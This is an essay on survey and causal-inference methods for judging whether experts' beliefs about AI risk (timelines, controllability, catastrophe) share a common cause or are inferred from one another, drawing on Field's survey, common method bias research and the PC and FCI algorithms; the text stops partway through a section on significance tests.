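# Do AI Risk Beliefs Share a Common Cause, or Is One Inferred from Another? Methods and Evidence

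## Why might a person's beliefs about AI risk go together?

People who build and study artificial intelligence disagree widely about whether it could end in catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites two estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe: 99% from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, and effectively zero from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. Most people with an overall estimate like these also hold views on narrower questions, such as how soon AI will outdo the best human scientists, whether it will have goals of its own, and whether anyone could switch it off. These views tend to go together. People who expect advanced AI soon often think it will be hard to control and fear the outcome, and people who doubt one of these things often doubt the others.

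To investigate the reasons for the disagreement, Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people. Most had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The list also included about 100 PhD students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and fellows of a Cambridge programme called ERA:AI, who made up most of the safety researchers in the sample. About 10% responded, and roughly two thirds of the 111 respondents were academics. Field based the questions on 42 interviews that another researcher, Vael Gates, had conducted with AI experts. Field used a language model to extract the interviewees' objections and counterarguments, then turned the top nine into statements for respondents to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

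Field then drew a diagram with a line between two answers wherever their correlation, r, was at least .25 and its p-value was below .05. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and at .25 one answer accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least that strong by chance if the two answers were unrelated. With 111 people, a correlation of about .19 passes the p-value test, so the .25 minimum is the stricter of the two rules.

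The responses form two clusters, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". In the first, respondents who agree that future AIs will be tools without goals also tend to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn a badly behaved AI off. In the second, those who believe that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control also tend to believe that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Views on whether to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, here meaning AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists) follow the same pattern. Respondents who want AGI built soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who think nobody should ever build it.

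Field chose the statements in the diagram because they had the strongest correlations, so the diagram makes the full set of beliefs look more closely connected than it is. The statement that some AIs may deserve moral consideration hardly correlated with the rest. The clusters of statements also don't show that people fall into two camps, since a smooth spread from unworried to very worried would produce the same lines. The safety researchers may have strengthened the correlations considerably, even though there were fewer than a dozen of them, because they gave extreme answers on several scales at once. They averaged 1.29 on the off switch, against 2.93 for academics, and 1.57 on whether the risks are overstated, against 3.27.

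### Five explanations

Suppose a respondent agrees that catastrophic AI risks are overstated and that we can always turn an AI off. At least five things could explain why the respondent gave both answers.

One possible reason is a shared disposition, meaning a lasting trait, outlook or loyalty that influences several beliefs at once. For example, a machine learning researcher who distrusts long abstract arguments wherever data are thin may doubt both that AIs will come to protect themselves and that AI will cause a catastrophe, without having derived either opinion from the other. Work on other hazards makes this idea plausible. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (2026), a study of US adults' answers to a Pew Research Center survey, uses the cultural theory of risk to explain why views on AI risk should vary together with attitudes to driving safety.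 According to that theory, people's worldviews influence how they perceive many dangers. If the two do vary together, a shared disposition is a better guess than inference, because hardly anyone infers the danger of traffic from the danger of AI.

But people also reason from premises to conclusions, which is called forward inference. For example, an engineer might become convinced that a capable system would resist shutdown, and therefore raise her estimate of the probability of catastrophe. The logical structure of disputes about AI risk is at least compatible with this. *Why They Disagree* (2025) traces differences of opinion about existential risk to their root premises. Causal claims make up 40% of these root premises, compared with 29% of premises in general, and forecasts make up 26%, compared with 11%. These percentages describe where the arguments diverge, but they don't establish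 that anyone reached a conclusion by following the argument, since people can also supply the premises afterwards.

A person's beliefs about AI risk may go together because of reverse inference, in which the person adjusts the premises to fit a bottom-line estimate they already hold. For example, a researcher who has said publicly that the risk is below 1% might hear a new argument that off switches will fail. Accepting the argument would make his estimate harder to defend, so he looks for a flaw and finds one. Reverse inference can also be reasonable. Someone who learns that a forecaster she trusts puts the risk at 30% has some reason to think the control problem is harder than she had supposed, even before she hears the forecaster's reasons.

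A person can also adopt a whole set of views from a social group. A student who joins a safety fellowship might pick up short timelines, the off-switch problem and a high estimate of catastrophe from the other fellows within a few months, while a student who joins a robotics lab might pick up the opposite views. Both could do so without a prior temperament for those views and without working out how they support one another. This may have happened among Field's safety researchers, since most of them came through a single fellowship.

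Finally, the pattern may be partly an artefact of the questionnaire, because some respondents tend to agree with any statement. In Field's survey, an unworried person would agree with all three statements in the tool cluster, and a worried person would agree with both statements in the agent cluster. A habit of agreeing would therefore strengthen the correlations within each cluster and make the two clusters look less opposed than they are. Field deliberately mixed the direction of the wording, which is good practice, but the clusters divide exactly where the direction changes, which is a reason for some caution.

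These explanations can all apply to the same person. For example, a student's taste for speculative argument (disposition) might lead him to join a safety group and adopt its timelines without much thought (package). He might later work out for himself what short timelines imply for the chance of solving the control problem (forward inference). After a few years of public commitment, he might start to judge opposing arguments rather harshly (reverse inference). The useful question is how much of a correlation each explanation accounts for.

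### Arrows, latent variables and loadings

Causal diagrams help distinguish these explanations. Rohrer (2018) explains in *Thinking Clearly About Correlations and Causation* that an arrow from A to B means that directly manipulating A would change B. Forward inference is "hard to control → catastrophe likely", and reverse inference is "catastrophe likely → hard to control". Several arrows in sequence form a chain, as in "resists shutdown → hard to control → catastrophe likely". A shared disposition forms a fork, as in "hard to control ← disposition → catastrophe likely". Chains and forks both produce correlations, but in a fork neither belief affects the other.

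Two features of these diagrams matter for surveys of AI experts. First, they allow no loops. If a person's premises shape her estimate, which then shapes her premises, the diagram has to show them at separate times, such as the premises in January, the estimate in June and the premises again in December. Second, two beliefs that both affect a third thing are not correlated for that reason alone, but they can be correlated among people with a particular value of the third thing, such as those who replied to a survey email. If experts with a firm all-round position, worried or dismissive, reply more often than those with mixed views, beliefs will be more strongly correlated among the people who reply than in the profession as a whole. Nine in ten people did not reply to Field's survey, so this could explain part of its correlations. Field lists self-selection among the survey's limitations.

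A disposition is not something a survey can observe directly. Statisticians handle it as a latent variable, an unmeasured quantity that they infer from the answers it is supposed to influence. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, describe the usual model as an ordinary regression whose explanatory variable happens to be invisible:

answer = loading × latent variable + everything else that affects this answer

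The factor loading is how much the expected answer goes up when the latent variable goes up by one unit. If every variable has a standard deviation of 1, and the "everything else" for one answer is unrelated to the "everything else" for another, the correlation between the two answers is the product of their loadings. Loadings of .6 and .5 give a correlation of .30. Two loadings of .5 give .25, which is just enough for a line in Field's diagram.

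The model also implies that the answers are uncorrelated among people who share the same value of the latent variable. If general unease about technology fully explained the correlation, then among equally uneasy people, knowing someone's view on off switches would not help you predict how likely they think catastrophe is. But a single arrow of strength .30 between the two beliefs, pointing either way, also gives a correlation of .30, so you cannot determine from the correlation alone which diagram is correct.

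### Changing one belief from outside

Political scientists have two useful terms for this problem, static constraint and dynamic constraint. *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* (Coppock and Green, 2022) takes them from Philip Converse's 1964 essay on the political beliefs of ordinary voters. Static constraint is how well one of a person's beliefs predicts the others at a single time. Field's clusters are evidence of static constraint. Dynamic constraint is how much a change in one belief changes related beliefs. *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies* (Keskintürk, 2025) describes it as people revising related beliefs to stay consistent when they change their mind on one point.

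Changing one belief and measuring the others can distinguish the two explanations. Researchers could choose half of 1,000 people at random and persuade them that engineers could not reliably shut down an advanced AI. They would say nothing about how soon such an AI might arrive, about catastrophe, or about who holds which opinion. They would then ask all 1,000 people for their bottom-line estimate. The belief about shutdown is the target belief, and the change in it is the first-stage effect. The estimate is a non-target belief, and any change in it is spillover. The table shows the results expected under each explanation alone, both for this experiment and for the opposite one, which changes only the estimate.

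| Explanation | Only the belief about control changes: the estimate... | Only the estimate changes: the belief about control... |
|---|---|---|
| Shared disposition | stays | stays |
| Forward inference | moves | stays |
| Reverse inference | stays | moves |
| Package from a group | stays, unless the tie to the group changes too | stays, with the same exception |
| Questionnaire artefact | stays | stays |

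So the experiment is good for detecting inference but poor for distinguishing between the remaining explanations. Researchers need other methods for that, such as measuring people's traits separately or wording the questions differently.

A change this clean seldom happens in real life. Coppock and Green require the change to be genuine, large enough for its effects to show, and specific to one topic. Big events usually don't meet the last requirement. The release of ChatGPT changed experts' sense of how fast AI was progressing, but it may also have changed their sense of how easily people can steer such systems. If both beliefs changed afterwards, neither change need have caused the other. Coppock and Green therefore use randomised experiments with narrow treatments.

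Even then, a positive result is harder to interpret than a negative one. Coppock and Green's diagram includes the treatment, the two attitudes, and an unmeasured belief system that may influence both attitudes. Their assumptions allow six arrows, in 32 possible combinations. If only the target attitude moves, the belief system does not pass the change along in any combination that fits the result. If both move, the treatment may have changed the second attitude directly. For example, a frightening passage about shutdown might raise anyone's estimate of doom through its tone. Coppock and Green use "dynamic constraint" in a stricter sense, for change that travels through the underlying belief system. The wider sense seems more useful for AI risk because it includes the direct effect of one belief on another, which is what forward inference would be.

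### Populations and persons

Surveys also measure something different from what the five explanations are about. A correlation across 111 experts describes how people differ from one another, while inference happens within one person. The relationship between two beliefs can even have opposite signs at these two levels. For example, people with shorter timelines may, on average, give higher estimates of catastrophe, yet one of them might see a powerful new system that behaves very well and both shorten her timelines and lower her estimate.

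Research on political beliefs suggests that this problem occurs in practice. Brandt and Morgan (2021), in *Between-person methods provide limited insight about within-person belief systems*, used data from the Netherlands and the United States that surveyed the same people repeatedly over six months to ten years. Most of the variation in political beliefs came from stable differences between people. Correlations between people were larger than correlations within a person over time, and sometimes had the opposite sign. Most researchers have only single surveys, and these gave results closest to the between-person correlations. In *How we connect our political beliefs*, Brandt and Grossmann discuss how Americans who are pro-choice on abortion also tend to oppose the death penalty, though changing a person's mind about abortion wouldn't necessarily change their view of the death penalty.

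Latent variables have the same problem. A loading describes how people high on the latent variable differ on average from people low on it. Borsboom and colleagues argue that such a model says almost nothing about processes within an individual, and that assuming the same structure holds within each person is a separate step, which the data cannot test. A factor called "technological unease" might fit experts' answers well even if no individual expert's answers changed with her unease.

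### What this means for arguing about a crux

A crux is a question on which a change of mind would change a person's view of AI risk. Much debate about AI aims to find the crux and settle it, an approach that depends on forward inference. Even when that inference works perfectly, a change in belief about the crux usually produces a smaller change in the estimate of risk. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that advanced AI will be hard to control, a 40% chance of catastrophe if it is, and a 2% chance if it isn't. Their overall estimate of catastrophe should be 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 2% = 21%. If they then raise the chance that AI will be hard to control by 30 points, to 80%, their overall estimate should rise by only about 11 points, to 32%.

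Often the two sides don't share a crux. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor defend their view that AI will change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, against *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence. For Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, a central question is whether AI systems will be able to improve themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor think that obstacles outside the technology would hold such systems back in any case, so conceding that AI could improve itself would not change their conclusion. They say that assumptions, vocabulary, readings of the evidence and predictions "reinforce each other and form a tight bundle", and they warn that mixing parts of the two worldviews risks inconsistency. But the bundle may be looser than this suggests, since they also grant that a reader can coherently accept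 their case on economic effects and reject their case on safety.

If people's views on AI risk come mainly from a disposition or a group, changing someone's mind about whether we can always turn an AI off will do little to change their other views. In Field's survey, experts who knew the safety literature were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence" (the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation) correlated at −.23 with the view that the risks are overstated. Field concludes that communication about AI safety should start by teaching the concepts, which makes sense if knowing the concepts causes the worry. But worried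 people may read more of the literature, or people may pick up both the vocabulary and the worry from a fellowship. The short readings that Field gave the same experts produced no clear change in their views.

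## How much of the correlation comes from the way the questions are asked?

Two answers from the same person on the same form can be correlated because a habit of answering affects both, whatever the person believes. Psychologists call this common method variance, meaning correlation that comes from how researchers collect answers rather than from what they want to measure. The standard account, *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research* (Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2003), cites an analysis of 70 earlier studies in which method accounted for about 26% of the variation in a typical measure and 41% in measures of attitudes. Much of this evidence concerns jobs, managers and consumers, and the attitude measures are the closest it comes to opinions about AI.

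### Habits with rating scales

Some people tend to agree with any statement (agreement bias), and some prefer the ends of the scale. Suppose two engineers are equally and mildly worried about AI, but one marks 4 out of 5 for both "AI will be hard to control" and "AI could cause a catastrophe", while the other marks 5 for both. If many respondents differ in this way, the two answers will be correlated even among people with identical views. The review *Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that both habits stay fairly constant throughout a survey.

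People also like to look consistent. A respondent who has just agreed that nobody could switch off an advanced AI may feel awkward about giving a 1% chance of catastrophe two questions later, and write 10% instead. Podsakoff and colleagues (2003) count this as a source of bias, along with respondents' own theories about which things go together. Treating such theories as bias makes sense in research on managers, because an employee who assumes that charismatic managers are effective may rate her manager as effective without having noticed whether he is. But forward inference consists of applying a theory that uncontrollable AI leads to catastrophe, so a researcher who removed the theory's effect as bias would be removing one of the explanations under test. It is harder to classify respondents who connect the two beliefs only when they see the questions together.

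The order of the questions therefore matters. The 2024 review describes an experiment that varied the distance between pairs of items. Items on unrelated subjects correlated at .04 when they were six places apart and .09 when they were adjacent. For items with similar meanings, the correlation rose from .35 to .62. The surrounding questions can also have a large effect. In another study, ratings of how favourable and how fair an outcome was correlated at .10 when the questions were placed among positive items and .50 when they were placed among negative ones. Opening a survey with six questions about AI disasters might similarly affect the correlations between later answers.

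### How large is the effect?

A simple formula gives the correlation a researcher will observe between two answers:

observed r = (trait loading 1 × trait loading 2 × true r) + (method loading 1 × method loading 2)

The trait loading is how strongly an answer reflects the belief, and the method loading is how strongly it reflects the habit. Suppose the true correlation between two beliefs is .30, both trait loadings are .8 and both method loadings are .4. The belief part is .8 × .8 × .30 = .19, and the method part is .4 × .4 = .16. The observed correlation is .35, and nearly half of it comes from method. This calculation assumes that the same habit affects both answers. If each answer reflects a different habit, the method part is .16 times the correlation between the two habits.

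If the habit is agreement bias, and the researcher words one item the opposite way and reverses its score, someone who agrees with everything gets a high score on one item and a low score on the other. The method part is then subtracted, so the observed correlation falls to .19 − .16 = .03, even though the people and their beliefs are the same.

This could affect the two clusters among Field's nine statements. With the loadings above, two statements worded in the same direction would correlate at .35, and two worded in opposite directions at −.03. Only the first pair would reach the .25 needed for a line in Field's diagram, so a single range of opinion could appear there as two clusters. A true correlation of only .14 would also be enough for a line between two statements worded in the same direction. These loadings are invented, though, and we can't estimate the real ones from Field's survey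 because it worded each idea in only one way.

Some methodologists think the problem is exaggerated. Bozionelos and Simmering (2022), in *Methodological threat or myth?*, argue that answers also contain random error, which weakens correlations and tends to offset the inflation. They cite a simulation in which, for measures of typical reliability, method had to account for more than 60% of the variance before it inflated correlations enough to mislead. In their own review of 1,710 studies of human resource management, statistical tests for the bias seldom detected it.

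In the 2003 review's figures, a true correlation of .30 between a typical pair of attitudes is measured as .32, because method variance adds about .23 and random error removes almost as much. Two unrelated attitudes would still show a correlation of about .23, because there is no true correlation for random error to shrink. The critics' argument is therefore more reassuring about strong correlations than about weak ones, and many of the correlations in surveys of AI beliefs are weak.

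The tests are also less informative than they seem. The most popular one checks whether a single factor explains more than half of the variation in all the answers. Podsakoff and colleagues object in the 2024 review that an answering habit can distort correlations even when it explains much less than half of the variation, and they recommend that researchers stop using the test.

### Habits with probabilities

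Asking for a probability avoids agreement bias, since there is no statement to agree with, but some people answer 50% when they mean that they have no idea. Suppose 90 out of 100 respondents give figures averaging 5% for both loss of control and catastrophe, with a standard deviation of 5 points and no relation between the two. The other ten have no idea and answer 50% to both. The correlation across all 100 is about .89, even though the two beliefs are unrelated among the people who hold them.

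People also round, and many avoid very small numbers. Someone who thinks one risk is 0.2% and another is 0.6% may write 1% for both. How much this happens depends on the answer format. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public about human extinction by 2100, the median was 5% when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of dying from lightning.

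The format and the examples both changed, so it isn't clear which caused the drop. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an institute staff member expected a smaller effect among experts, most of whom had already formed considered views, and among "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. That seems likely, but a reader pointed out that the effect could be a thousand times smaller and still make a massive difference to risk estimates.

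People can attach different numbers to the same opinion, which affects correlations. If one forecaster writes 1% for "possible but extremely unlikely" and another writes 0.001%, and each does so for every question, answers to different questions will be correlated even if the two forecasters agree about everything.

Researchers often convert probabilities to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). In percentage points, 0.01% and 0.14% are almost identical, and a few people who answer 50% or 90% can dominate the correlation. In log-odds, 0.01% and 0.14% are about as far apart as 7% and 50%. This helps if the small numbers reflect real differences of belief, but if they reflect people's habits in choosing small numbers, log-odds magnify the effect of those habits. An answer of exactly 0% has no log-odds, so the researcher has to substitute a small positive number, and the correlation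 may depend on whether that number is 0.1% or one in a trillion. It's best to report the results on both scales.

### Do worried people give high figures for everything?

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament in 2022, participants who estimated higher risks from AI also tended to estimate higher risks from biological threats and nuclear weapons. Some of this correlation could come from sound reasoning, since AI might help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

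It's harder to see how AI is connected to natural catastrophes, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy, 2023) looks at the participants' forecasts of a natural catastrophe that would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The third of participants most concerned about AI gave a 0.14% chance of this by 2100, while the least concerned third gave 0.01%.

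Clancy takes this as a sign of bias and thinks the specialists are probably too pessimistic. People who worry too much about catastrophes may be more likely to become experts on them, whereas forecasters who are generally too optimistic find out when their forecasts fail. The argument about who becomes an expert is plausible, but the asteroid figures don't show that pessimism is the cause. A habit of writing larger numbers would produce the same gap, and so would a considered view that societies cope badly with large shocks of any kind. Still, something other than beliefs about AI seems to affect people's forecasts.

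*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compares how likely US voters and AI experts thought 18 harmful scenarios were. The voters' ratings formed several clusters. For example, voters who thought geopolitical threats from AI were likely also tended to expect catastrophic ones. The experts' ratings had few such links. If people simply gave high or low figures to everything, the experts' ratings should have been linked too, but the expert sample was small, which makes links harder to detect.

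### Remedies and their weaknesses

The simplest remedy is to word half of the items in each direction. In the worked example, the average of .35 and .03 is .19, which is the part of the correlation that comes from beliefs. But balancing the wording only removes agreement bias. Someone who prefers the ends of the scale will strongly agree with one wording and strongly disagree with the other, so reversing the score puts both answers back at the same end. People also misread negative statements, and negatively worded items sometimes cluster together regardless of their content.

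In a multitrait-multimethod design, researchers measure each belief in at least two ways, such as a rating and a probability. They then compare how strongly two beliefs correlate when measured the same way and when measured differently. With the loadings above, these correlations would be .35 and .19, and the difference of .16 is due to method. In the 2024 review by Podsakoff and colleagues, method accounted for an average of 24% of the variance across seven analyses of such designs. The comparison works fully only if the two methods share no sources of bias, and they often do. The 2003 figures for attitudes assume a correlation of .56 between methods. The design also requires a long questionnaire, and rating how hard AI will be to control isn't quite the same task as giving a probability that humans will lose control of it.

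Researchers can also ask the questions at different times. In the 2024 review, correlations between answers from a single occasion were typically 1.2 to 1.4 times as large as those between answers from different occasions, though for one type of pair they were slightly smaller. A gap of three weeks to a month made an appreciable difference, but a gap of an hour didn't. Respondents forget their earlier answers, so they have less opportunity to match them, but any general tendency to agree with statements will probably persist. They may also change their minds about AI within a month, which weakens the correlation for a reason unrelated to how the questions are asked. In management research, collecting the two measures from different people has a larger effect, but only the respondent can report her own estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

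A marker variable is a question that resembles the others in format but is unrelated in content. The asteroid forecast is a good candidate. Suppose people's probabilities for loss of control and for AI catastrophe correlate at .50, and each correlates at .40 with their asteroid forecast. Holding the asteroid forecast constant leaves a correlation of (.50 − .40 × .40) / (1 − .40²), or about .40. The drop of .10 could reflect a habit in how people use numbers or a general disposition to expect disaster, so a researcher who wants to detect a shared disposition shouldn't discard it. The calculation also doesn't correct for the wish to look consistent, because an answer about asteroids doesn't commit anyone to a particular answer about AI.

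### When the answer isn't a probability

Respondents may also have answered a different question from the one researchers report. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular forecasting survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, when that date came, as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts expected 23% to choose rapid progress and 28% to choose slow. The institute first reported these figures as the probabilities experts assigned to the scenarios.

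Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a panelist gives a 60% chance that progress will be rapid. She expects 70% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it is, and 10% if it isn't. Her expected share is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10% = 46%, though she might reasonably write 70%, the share she thinks most likely, and neither figure matches her 60% probability. A member of the institute's staff defended the design because the institute can reward accurate forecasts by comparing them with a later vote, which is an advantage for a question with no objective answer. But the critics were right about the reporting, and the institute changed it to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

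The distinction matters when correlating these answers with other beliefs about AI. A panelist who expects little progress but thinks her colleagues are easily impressed could give a high figure for the rapid scenario. If only one question asked for the panel's verdict, this would mostly add noise and weaken the answers' correlation with other beliefs. If several did, her opinion of her colleagues would affect all her answers to them, and the answers would be correlated partly for that reason.

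## Can a single survey separate a common cause from a chain of inference?

We can't tell from a correlation between two beliefs whether one was inferred from the other or both come from a shared disposition, but measuring a third belief can help. Suppose a survey asks experts how soon they expect advanced AI, how hard it will be to control, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. If experts reason from timelines to control and from control to catastrophe, timelines should be unrelated to estimates of catastrophe among those who agree about control. If general unease about technology produces all three answers, timelines and estimates of catastrophe should stay related even among experts who agree about control.

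### Holding one belief constant

Two beliefs are conditionally independent given a third if, among people who share a view on the third, knowing one of the two doesn't help you predict the other. Suppose that, whatever their timelines, 60% of experts who think control is hard give a high estimate of the risk of catastrophe, compared with 10% of those who think it is easy. If 80% of experts with short timelines and 30% of those with long timelines think control is hard, high estimates will be twice as common in the short-timeline group (50% against 25%). But the difference disappears if you compare only experts who agree on whether control is hard.

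When answers are finely graded, few people share exactly the same view, so researchers calculate a partial correlation instead. They predict both timelines and catastrophe from the answer about control, then correlate what is left over. With T for timelines, H for how hard control is and C for catastrophe, the formula is:

r(TC given H) = [r(TC) − r(TH) × r(HC)] / √([1 − r(TH)²] × [1 − r(HC)²])

In a chain with links of .7, timelines and catastrophe correlate at .7 × .7 = .49. The numerator of the formula is then .49 − .49, so the partial correlation, with views on control held fixed, is 0. If an unmeasured disposition instead causes all three beliefs, each with a loading of .7, every pair of beliefs correlates at .49, and the partial correlation is (.49 − .49²) / (1 − .49²) = .33. Some correlation remains because an expert's view on control is an imperfect measure of her disposition, so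 experts who agree about control still differ in how uneasy they are.

| What produces the answers | T and H | H and C | T and C | T and C given H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: timelines → control → catastrophe | .70 | .70 | .49 | 0 |
| Shared disposition behind all three | .49 | .49 | .49 | .33 |
| Timelines → control, and both → catastrophe | .49 | .49 | .49 | .33 |

The last row fits an expert who thinks short timelines make control harder and also make catastrophe more likely for other reasons, such as a rushed military race. If timelines and control each have a direct effect of .33 on catastrophe, the correlations are the same as those a shared disposition would produce. A partial correlation of .33 is therefore not evidence for a shared disposition, although a partial correlation of zero would be evidence against it as the whole explanation.

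### Why the direction stays hidden

The chain in the table is forward inference. In a reverse chain, an expert who is already sure of catastrophe decides that control must be hard, and then that AI must be coming soon. In a fork, her view on control affects her views on both timing and catastrophe. With links of .7, all three diagrams give the same correlations and a partial correlation of 0. In *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) explain that no set of independence tests can distinguish these structures.

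Ni, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Causal Structural Modeling of Survey Questionnaires*, count 25 possible loop-free causal diagrams of three variables. If a chain produced the data, independence tests rule out 22 of them. The tests can't distinguish between the remaining three, which are the chain, its reverse and a common cause, even with an infinite sample.

A survey might still show which belief is in the middle. Suppose experts settle on an estimate of catastrophe and adjust both their timelines and their views on control to fit it. Timelines and control would then be independent given catastrophe, which the forward chain doesn't predict. But a chain from timelines to catastrophe to control would give the same result, so the survey wouldn't show the direction of influence.

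The exception is a collider, in which two unrelated beliefs both affect a third. If timelines and control were uncorrelated and each correlated at .5 with catastrophe, their partial correlation given catastrophe would be −.33. Among experts who gave catastrophe the same probability, those less worried about timelines would tend to be more worried about control. No chain or fork produces this pattern, so it would reveal forward inference. But this test only works if the premises are unrelated, and people's views on timelines and control tend to be correlated.

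### The PC algorithm

With more than a few beliefs, researchers let software run the tests. The best-known procedure is PC, short for Peter-Clark after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. As Averin and colleagues describe it, PC works as follows:

1. Draw a line between every pair of variables.
2. Remove the line between any two variables that are independent.
3. Test each remaining pair while holding one neighbouring variable constant, then two, and so on. Whenever a test finds independence, remove the line and record which variables were held constant.
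4. Look for places where A and B both have a line to M but not to each other. If M was not among the variables that made A and B independent, draw arrows from both into M, making it a collider.
5. Add any further arrows needed to avoid creating a new collider or a loop.

Given accurate data from the chain, PC removes the line between timelines and catastrophe because they are independent when control is held constant. This also means that control isn't a collider. The other two lines stay, because their partial correlations are about .57, and the output is "timelines — control — catastrophe" without arrows. PC draws an arrow only when every diagram compatible with the tests has that arrow, and leaves a plain line when the direction differs among those diagrams.

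When a shared disposition causes all three beliefs, PC removes no lines and returns a triangle without arrows. PC assumes that the survey has measured every common cause, so each line stands for a direct effect of one belief on another. PC therefore cannot give the correct answer, which is that none of the beliefs affects the others.

PC also assumes faithfulness, meaning that no effects cancel out exactly. Short timelines might make experts more worried about control, and so about catastrophe, but also reassure them that advanced AI will resemble today's fairly obedient chatbots. If the two effects were equally strong, timelines and catastrophe would be uncorrelated, and PC would wrongly remove the line between them.

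### FCI and unmeasured causes

Unlike PC, Fast Causal Inference (FCI) does not assume that the survey measured every common cause. It begins like PC, then runs extra tests, because an unmeasured cause can leave two variables correlated even when neither directly affects the other. FCI also uses more kinds of mark. *Causal Discovery and Prediction* (2023) explains that an arrowhead or a tail at the end of a line means that the mark is the same in all compatible diagrams, and a circle means that it differs among them. A line with arrowheads at both ends represents a hidden common cause.

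When a shared disposition causes the beliefs, FCI returns a triangle with circles at both ends of every edge. This result is compatible with a shared disposition, direct inference or a mixture of the two, so FCI avoids PC's mistake but cannot determine which explanation is right.

FCI is more informative about the chain. It removes the line between timelines and catastrophe and leaves circles at the ends of the other two lines. A disposition might still link timelines to control, but control can't be a collider, so it must affect at least one of the other two beliefs, unless the way people were selected into the sample created the pattern. That would be evidence that people infer one belief from another, even if we didn't know in which direction.

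A survey can show the direction of influence only if it records a fact about each respondent that directly affects just one of the beliefs. Suppose that experience in chip design correlates at .30 with beliefs about timelines and has no other connection to beliefs about catastrophe. If timeline beliefs affect catastrophe beliefs with a strength of .49, chip experience should correlate at about .15 with catastrophe beliefs, and at 0 once timeline beliefs are held constant. If a disposition produces both beliefs, or if catastrophe beliefs affect timeline beliefs, chip experience should not correlate with catastrophe beliefs at all. If the survey also recorded a similar fact that directly affects only catastrophe beliefs, FCI could even identify a hidden common cause, which it marks with a two-headed arrow.

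A method called Local Causal Discovery searches for patterns like this. *An Upper Bound for Random Measurement Error in Causal Discovery* (Blom, Klimovskaia et al., 2018) describes its starting point as a variable that none of the other measured variables causes. Chip experience seems a reasonable candidate, since few people could have acquired it because of their survey answers. But people who fear AI may avoid the chip industry, and those who enter it may adopt their colleagues' opinions on other subjects. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .15 would also require about 360 respondents. A better starting variable is one that the researcher assigns at random, such as a short text about timelines, though that turns the survey into an experiment.

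### When the middle question is noisy

All this assumes that answers measure beliefs perfectly. Suppose the question about control has a reliability of .7, meaning that 70% of the variation in the answers reflects people's beliefs and the rest is random error. In the chain, its correlations with timelines and catastrophe fall from .70 to .70 × √.7 = .59, while timelines and catastrophe still correlate at .49. The partial correlation is now (.49 − .34) / (1 − .34), or about .22. Experts who gave the same answer about control don't all hold the same belief about it, so their timelines still help predict their estimates of catastrophe.

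A shared disposition with loadings of .70, .84 and .70 gives exactly these correlations. The two models match because in both, the survey has failed to measure something that connects all three answers. In the chain, the unmeasured thing is the expert's true view of how hard AI is to control, which depends on her timelines and affects her other two answers. A researcher could easily mistake this view for a "technological unease" that influences all three.

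Measurement error can also reverse an arrow. In an example from Blom and colleagues, exercise burns calories, which causes weight loss. If the measure of calories is noisy enough, exercise and calories can look independent once weight loss is controlled for, as though losing weight burned calories. For one chain of this kind with a sample of 100, they calculated that Local Causal Discovery would reverse the second arrow when error made up more than about 30% of the variation in the middle measurement. At around 25%, the test results would contradict one another, and no diagram that met the usual assumptions could fit them. The outcome also depended on the sample size, so two surveys of different sizes could produce different diagrams for the same population.

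A vague question about control and a precise one about catastrophe could therefore make forward inference look like reverse inference. Asking about control in several ways would let researchers estimate the reliability of the answers and correct the correlations. In the example, dividing .59 by √.7 restores the correlation of .70 and returns the partial correlation to 0. But the correction works only for random error, not for habits such as agreeing with everything.

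A fourth belief offers a test that random error doesn't spoil. Suppose the survey also asks whether governments should pause AI development. For four beliefs numbered 1 to 4, Blom and colleagues use a result about these products of correlations:

r(12) × r(34), r(13) × r(24), r(14) × r(23)

If one common cause lies behind all four answers, the three products of correlations are equal. With loadings of .7, each is .49 × .49 = .24. In a chain from timelines to control to catastrophe to a pause, with links of .7, the timelines-control correlation times the catastrophe-pause correlation is .49, and the other two products are .24. Random error shrinks all three products by the same factor, so it doesn't change whether they are equal. But at a reliability of .7 for every question, the chain gives .24, .12 and .12, and the smaller gap takes more respondents to detect. Even if the products are equal,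 the common cause could be one of the four beliefs, such as an estimate of catastrophe from which people derive the other three.

### Small samples and five-point scales

To decide whether a partial correlation differs from zero, the usual test calculates:

√(n − k − 3) × arctanh(partial r)

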